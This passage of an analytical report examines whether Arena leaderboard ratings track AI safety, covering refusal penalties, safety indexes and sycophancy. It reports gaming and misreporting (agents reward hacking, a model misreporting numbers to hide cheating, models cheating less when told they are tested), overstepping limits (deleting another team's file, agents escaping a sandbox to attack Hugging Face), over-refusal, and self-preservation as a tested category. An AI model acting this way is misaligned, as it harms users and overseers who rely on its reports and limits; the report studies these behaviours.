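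| 2% | 49.2% | 6 | 5 |
| 5% | 48.0% | 14 | 12 |
| 10% | 46.0% | 28 | 24 |

Refusal rates near 1% are realistic for some current models. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test on 610 mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal to 1.6% and Claude Fable 5 to 0.5%. None of the other models refused. If the two models refused as often on Arena and lost 90% of those votes, refusals would lower Opus 5's rating by about 4 points and Fable 5's by about 1.

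A difference of 3 points is smaller than most of the confidence intervals on Arena's leaderboard, and a small improvement on other prompts can offset it. For example, a model that refuses 5% of prompts and loses 90% of those battles needs to win only 52.1% of the rest to win half its battles overall.

Harmful requests are too rare on Arena to produce a large rating gap. Chiang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3% of users' requests. Even if model A refused every flagged request, model B carried out every one, and A lost 90% of those votes, the refusals would put A only about 8 points behind B, which is less than the margin of error on Gemini 4 Carbon's rating. An overall gap therefore can't show whether two models differ greatly in how they handle harmful requests.

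Even a precise rating would not show why a model lost. Suppose models A and B each refuse 2% of prompts. A refuses only requests for help with crimes, while B helps with those and refuses only harmless requests. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals had an expected score of 33.5% on flagged prompts and 26% on the others. At those scores, A would finish only about 1 rating point ahead of B, though almost anyone would consider A safer and more useful.

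Style control probably makes the penalty smaller still, because refusals are usually short and the fit adjusts for much shorter answers tending to lose. If a refusal has 30 tokens and the other answer has 470, the relative difference in length is −0.88. Suppose one standard deviation of this measure is 0.3. With LMSYS's 2024 length coefficient, the refusal's predicted chance of winning against an equally strong model would then be 33% instead of 50%. Because length would account for much of the loss, the model's rating would fall by roughly half as much as it would without style control.

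### How Arena handles harmful prompts and refusals

A set of 33,000 Arena conversations that LMSYS (2023) released includes tags from OpenAI's moderation tool and separate tags for toxic content. The log of 1.8 million Arena battles that Chen and colleagues analysed has a flag for refusals. Analysts can use that flag to refit the ratings excluding refusals, but they would need the text of the conversations to check which refusals were justified.

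It is less clear what Arena does with these battles when it computes the ratings. Neither the rules Arena published in April 2026 nor Arena's current ones mention refusals or harmful prompts. The choice matters for a cautious model. Suppose a model refuses all harmful requests, which make up 3% of prompts, and needlessly refuses another 2%. Its rival refuses nothing, and the two are otherwise equal. If the cautious model loses 90% of the battles in which it refuses:

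| Battles in the fit | Points the cautious model loses |
|---|---|
| All battles | 14 |
| All except those on harmful prompts | 6 |
| All except those with a refusal | 0 |

Leaving out harmful prompts removes the reward for complying with them and keeps the penalty for over-refusal. That seems the fairest choice for a rating of helpfulness, but it depends on a moderation tool that makes mistakes, and the rating then doesn't measure how models respond to harmful requests. Leaving out all refusals hides over-refusal too, and it gives developers an incentive to have models decline prompts they would probably answer badly, since declining would avoid a loss.

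The effect of a provider's filter on a model's rating depends on how the site handles blocked prompts. If the voter sees an empty answer, the model almost certainly loses. If the site treats the block as a technical failure and discards the battle, the rating doesn't change. In that case, the same caution would lower a model's rating when the model writes the refusal itself, but not when a filter blocks the prompt.

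Arena's other rules can affect refusals by accident. According to Chiang and colleagues, the filter that protects the models' anonymity also checks for company names, so it could remove a refusal that begins by naming the model's developer. The model would then avoid the penalty. The April 2026 rules also let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model on Arena. These standing instructions, which a model receives before the user's message, can make it more or less likely to refuse. The current rules no longer include the sentence that allowed developers to choose the prompt.

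Arena measures safety separately for agents with its Alignment Index, which its *Product Changelog* dates to October 2026. The index covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. None of these categories shows whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests.

### Two readings of the penalty

One reading is that voters rightly punish unhelpful answers. Most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data followed prompts that a moderation tool classified as acceptable, and voters penalized refusals somewhat less when the request was clearly harmful. Voters also had little objection to caution itself. Answers with an ethical disclaimer did about as well overall as ordinary ones, though they won 27% of matchups against ordinary answers alone. On this reading, a model that loses points for refusing should refuse less often and explain its refusals better.

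The other reading is that ratings reward compliance. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won. The voter is also the person who made the request, so someone who wants help writing a fraudulent email can vote for the model that writes it, while the people who would receive the email have no vote. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, the motive behind a request had almost no effect on how ethically appropriate participants found the response, and what the model did had a far larger effect.

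The first reading is probably right for over-refusals, which seem to have been common in Pasch's data, and the second for requests that a model should turn down however much the user wants an answer. Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse, but notes that strict refusals can be legitimate where a service has legal duties or young users. A company running such a service might reasonably choose a model whose refusals lower its rating.

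## Do higher-rated models behave more safely?

Voters on Arena give one verdict on everything they notice in an answer, including how the model handled a risky request. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic collected separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness and found that the two could conflict.

### Separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues hired people to chat with a model that offered two answers at every turn. In some conversations, the workers asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which counted as the loser in the harmlessness data.

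The researchers then trained preference models on these choices. A preference model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would pick, on the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. A preference model trained only on the helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, meaning it was wrong well over half the time, and the reverse was also true. The likely reason is that when someone asks for help with a crime, the most helpful answer is usually the most harmful.

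Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted in finished chatbots. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues rated 24 versions of their models, using 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. Models trained only for helpfulness were more helpful, but also more harmful, than models trained for both.

The difference in harmlessness would have been larger if the researchers had not told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, because the models trained for both qualities were often evasive. The apparent safety gap between two models therefore depends partly on how judges treat evasive answers, which Arena leaves to each voter.

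A developer can make a model both more helpful and less harmful, but training for one doesn't automatically bring the other. Preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness choices learned to predict both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact mixture. Training with written principles also produced chatbots that were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

Arena's single rating gives harmlessness very little weight. Suppose models A and B are equally helpful, but A is 100 points ahead in harmlessness. If 3% of prompts are harmful, as OpenAI's moderation tool indicated in Arena's early data, and voters judge those prompts as Anthropic's workers did, A's expected score is:

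0.97 × 50% + 0.03 × 64% = 50.4%

That is a lead of 3 points. Even this may be too generous to A, because Arena's voters tend to penalize refusals.

### Safety tests that follow capability

Safety can also be measured without votes, but a safety test may mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title means presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

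Researchers collected dozens of models' results on standard capability tests. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of these results that best accounts for the differences between models, and took this average as each model's capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results of each safety test.

Scores on many safety tests rose strongly with capability. So did Arena's ratings, which Ren and colleagues counted among the measures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) cites two other results from the study. TruthfulQA, which uses 817 questions to test whether models repeat falsehoods, correlated strongly with capability. MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games, correlated negatively,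 so it must measure something other than capability.

TruthfulQA probably tracks capability because a model needs to know the truth before it can tell it. A later test, MASK, separates honesty from knowledge. The model first answers neutral questions, which establish what it believes, and is then pressured to say something different. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. Petrova and Burden note that honesty measured this way does not correlate with general capability.

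Their own study tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness to attack, acceptance of human oversight, and scheming. Many scenarios involve several messages, conflicting instructions or simulated tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' average scores, though it often disagreed with them about which specific failures had occurred.

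Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, which Petrova and Burden describe as a general alignment factor. The main exception was self-preservation, where models with higher scores tended to have lower general alignment.

Such a factor could simply be capability, but the results suggest that developers' training choices also matter a great deal. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, passed 79.2% of the scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 70.9%. The lowest-scoring of Anthropic's three models did better than the highest-scoring of Google's four.

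Two of these models, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, were only 5 points apart in Arena's general ratings in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 89.9% of the alignment scenarios, and Grok 4.1 passed 66.7%. The two sources may have used different reasoning settings, but a difference of 23 percentage points is far larger than one would expect from the general ratings.

### Four safety measures from late 2026

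Between October and December 2026, Arena and two other organisations published four measures of behaviour that voters rarely see or may not want to punish.

| Measure | Published | What it measures | Where the tasks come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Alignment Index | October | Unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion by agents | Real use of agents |
| Arena's agent safety leaderboard | December | How often agents carry out dangerous requests | 735 requests from real conversations |
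| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | December | Refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones | Four public tests and one of its own |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | December | How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks | 25 scenarios |

The Alignment Index, which Arena describes as a measure of agents' safety and alignment in the real world, is the closest of the four to everyday use. An unauthorized action might be deleting a file the user never mentioned. Deceptive completion is presumably the "bluffing" that Arena has found in agents.

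Arena's agent safety leaderboard measures whether AI agents help with cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena went through 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, for a total of about 55,000 runs, in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models judged whether the agent had helped.

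On average, the agents carried out the request in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often (3.6%), followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (8.4%). M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, complied most often (44.2%). Agents complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%).

Repeating a request makes a difference. Over five attempts, MiniMax's model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each attempt were an independent draw with a 44.2% chance of success, the figure would be about 95%:

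1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 0.95

The model therefore consistently refuses some requests and accepts others, while chance determines whether it refuses a smaller group. For a company that wants to prevent misuse, 68.3% is probably the more useful number, since a determined user can try again.

An agent's final answer can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In 29.5% of cases in the same data, the model had already taken some action before it eventually refused, so someone who read only the last message would see just the refusal. Models complied in 26.9% of runs when their first step was to use a tool, compared with 2.1% when they first replied in text.

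This first version is a preview and covers no proprietary models, so it can't be used to compare Claude, Gemini and GPT. Arena plans to test them next with the same method.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of 56 models, including proprietary ones. The index uses pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same kind of harm. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. A model that refused every request would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second.

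Arena voters tend to penalize any refusal, but a justified refusal raises a model's score on the index. Unlike Arena votes, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, including child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out subjects such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. This is realistic, because a motivated attacker could also run an open-weight model without a filter. But a proprietary model's score can reflect its developer's filters as well as the model's own behaviour.

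Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 safety tests and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Its cheating test covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Cheating here means reward hacking, which is passing the checks on a task without doing the task properly. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating can also have consequences outside a test, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

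Cheating rates differed greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But the test had only 25 scenarios, so the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

The ranking changes with the kind of safety. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Open-weight models from Moonshot, Nvidia and Z.ai were among the worst for cheating, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did well on Arena's dangerous requests. (Gray Swan may have tested a different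 Moonshot model.)

Other results agree more closely. On Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse, a single attack succeeded less often against Astra (1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones) than against Gemini 4 Neon (5.7% and 6.2%). Gemini 4 Neon also cheated more than Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol came between them on all three measures. This fits a general factor, but the evidence covers only three models from two companies.

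### Matching ratings with cheating rates

The table shows Gray Swan's cheating rates alongside Arena's results for 16 to 22 November 2026, as IT之家 listed them. A dash means the model was outside the part of the list that IT之家 published.

| Model | Text rating | Web-development rating | Agent net improvement | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 | 1,765 | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 | 1,819 | 19.1% | 4.1% |
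| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 | 1,824 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1,490 | – | – | 18.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 1,766 | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 1,754 | 11.3% | 1.1% |

Four models have both a text rating and a cheating rate. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.32, where a positive number means higher-rated models cheat less. This is almost no evidence of a relationship, because a third of the possible orderings of these four cheating rates would give a correlation at least as high. Without Hydrogen, the correlation is −0.87.

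Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks first on text with 1,527 points, could also change the correlation. Faisal puts the cheating rates of Google's Gemini 4 models between 8.0% and 19.5%. If Gray Swan's test included Carbon, then Carbon cheated at least about twice as often as Fable 5.2. Adding it would put the correlation between −0.36 and 0.05, depending on whether it cheated more or less than Hydrogen.

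Coding and agent ratings may be more relevant to safety than chat ratings because cheating takes place in agent tasks. Among the five models with these ratings, the rank correlation with safety is −0.15 for web development and −0.56 for agent work. The agents that improved users' results most were not the ones that cheated least. But with only five models, a rank correlation has to be perfect to pass the usual significance test, so these numbers can't establish a trade-off between ratings and safety.

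The settings also differ. On text, Arena ran Fable 5.2 at "Max" effort and the other three models at "High". Both Claude models' settings varied between lists, and Gray Swan doesn't give a setting with its headline rates. More reasoning could make a model more careful or better at finding loopholes, so it isn't clear which way a mismatch would move the rates.

Comparing two models directly is more informative, because some differences in cheating are too large to be chance. In early September 2026, IT之家 listed Gemini 3.8 Flash with a preliminary text rating of 1,494. Fable 5.2 had 1,503 in November. That is a 9-point gap, but four other Claude models that appeared in both tables fell by 1 to 3 points between those dates, so the gap on a common scale is probably nearer 11.

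Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over Flash gives it a 51.6% chance of winning a battle between them. The margin of error on that lead is about 13 points, so voters found the two models about equally good. In Gray Swan's test, Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Fable 5.2.

Comparing Claude Opus 5 with Flash avoids the problem of dates. In the September table, Opus 5 was rated 1,493, one point below Flash, and both ran at "High". Gray Swan found that Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, a much higher rate than Fable 5.2's but less than a quarter of Flash's.

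Arena's voters hardly ever see this kind of cheating, because a text battle usually gives a model no scorer to fool and no files to delete. Someone choosing a model to draft emails could reasonably ignore the cheating rates, but they matter to anyone giving an agent access to a company's files.

### How chasing votes can lead to flattery

A developer that trains or selects models for votes can also make them behave worse. The best-known example is sycophancy, which includes complimenting users, agreeing with their mistaken views and approving of their bad decisions.

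OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after users complained about its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

One cause was a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

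Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. It later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision.

This was not an attempt to climb Arena's leaderboard, and a thumbs-up on one answer differs from a choice between two, but both kinds of feedback measure what a user likes at the moment of reading. The harm from encouraging someone to quit a job or stop taking medicine appears later.

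Controlled experiments support this explanation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, those who received flattering responses about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

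*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with political opinions. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and made them more certain they were right. Participants also saw these chatbots as unbiased, which suggests that many people who vote on model responses wouldn't recognise this kind of flattery.

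Even rare flattery could matter near the top of a leaderboard. Suppose users express a mistaken view in 10% of prompts, and an answer that agrees with them wins 60% of those battles against one that corrects them. If two models are otherwise equal, the flattering model scores:

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51%

That equals 7 rating points, the same as Carbon's lead over Argon in November 2026. A developer who tests many variants and keeps the highest-rated one could unintentionally select the flattering variant. Style control wouldn't correct for this if both answers had the same length and formatting.

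Nobody knows how much flattery contributes to Arena's ratings. Surge AI lists it among the fastest ways to climb the leaderboard, along with long answers, heavy formatting and emoji. This is an opinion, and Surge AI sells human feedback to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in alternatives to Arena. The other three items are consistent with measured effects on votes, though. The benefit of flattery must also have a limit, because obvious flattery annoys people, as the reaction to GPT-4o showed.

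Tests can detect flattery better than votes because the tester decides in advance what a good answer should say. In one of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, a user with an unsound business plan claims experience at a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it defers to the claimed authority without new evidence. A voter in the user's position might well prefer the answer that defers.

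### Reasons to expect stronger models to be safer

Safety often requires ability, because a model has to interpret a request correctly to identify whether the request is harmful. A weak model that relies on alarming words will refuse harmless questions that contain them and miss dangerous questions that are carefully worded. A more capable model should also be better at following a developer's safety instructions when several apply at once.

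A model that stops refusing harmless requests will gain rating points from preference votes, and it will also score higher on the half of the Artificial Analysis index that measures answers to such requests. The rating and the index conflict mainly on requests that a model should refuse.

Petrova and Burden's results show that newer or larger models from the same developer often behave better:

| Earlier or smaller model | Pass rate | Newer or larger model | Pass rate |
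|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | GPT-5.2 | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.1% | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.7% | Qwen3 235B | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 44.6% | Mistral Large 3 | 42.8% |

The second model does better in five of the six rows. Arena's ratings have also risen from one generation to the next, so a comparison across several years would probably show a positive relationship between ratings and these safety scores. Part of that relationship would come from developers improving their safety training over the same period. Because of range restriction, it would also be little help in predicting which of two current leaders is safer.

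The Mistral row shows that larger models don't always behave better. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest pass rate of all 24 models, below both of the company's smaller models in the study.

Greater ability also makes the remaining failures more serious. Suppose a weak model complies with 10% of harmful requests, but only half of its help is useful. A stronger model complies with 6%, and all of its help is useful. The stronger model complies less often, but it gives useful help with 6% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for the weak model. *Safetywashing* found that knowledge relevant to weapons increases with general capability, so a lower compliance rate doesn't always mean less danger.

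Capable models may also recognise when someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

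The experiment took only a couple of days and its author calls the results very tentative, but they raise doubts about whether a low cheating rate on one test carries over to other settings. On a broader set of environments, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave both models the same rate, 4.1%. Fable 5.2 also sometimes misreported the numbers its solutions used, which at first made its cheating look like a grader's mistake. Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, stops developers from training on them, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested, even if the items are new to it.
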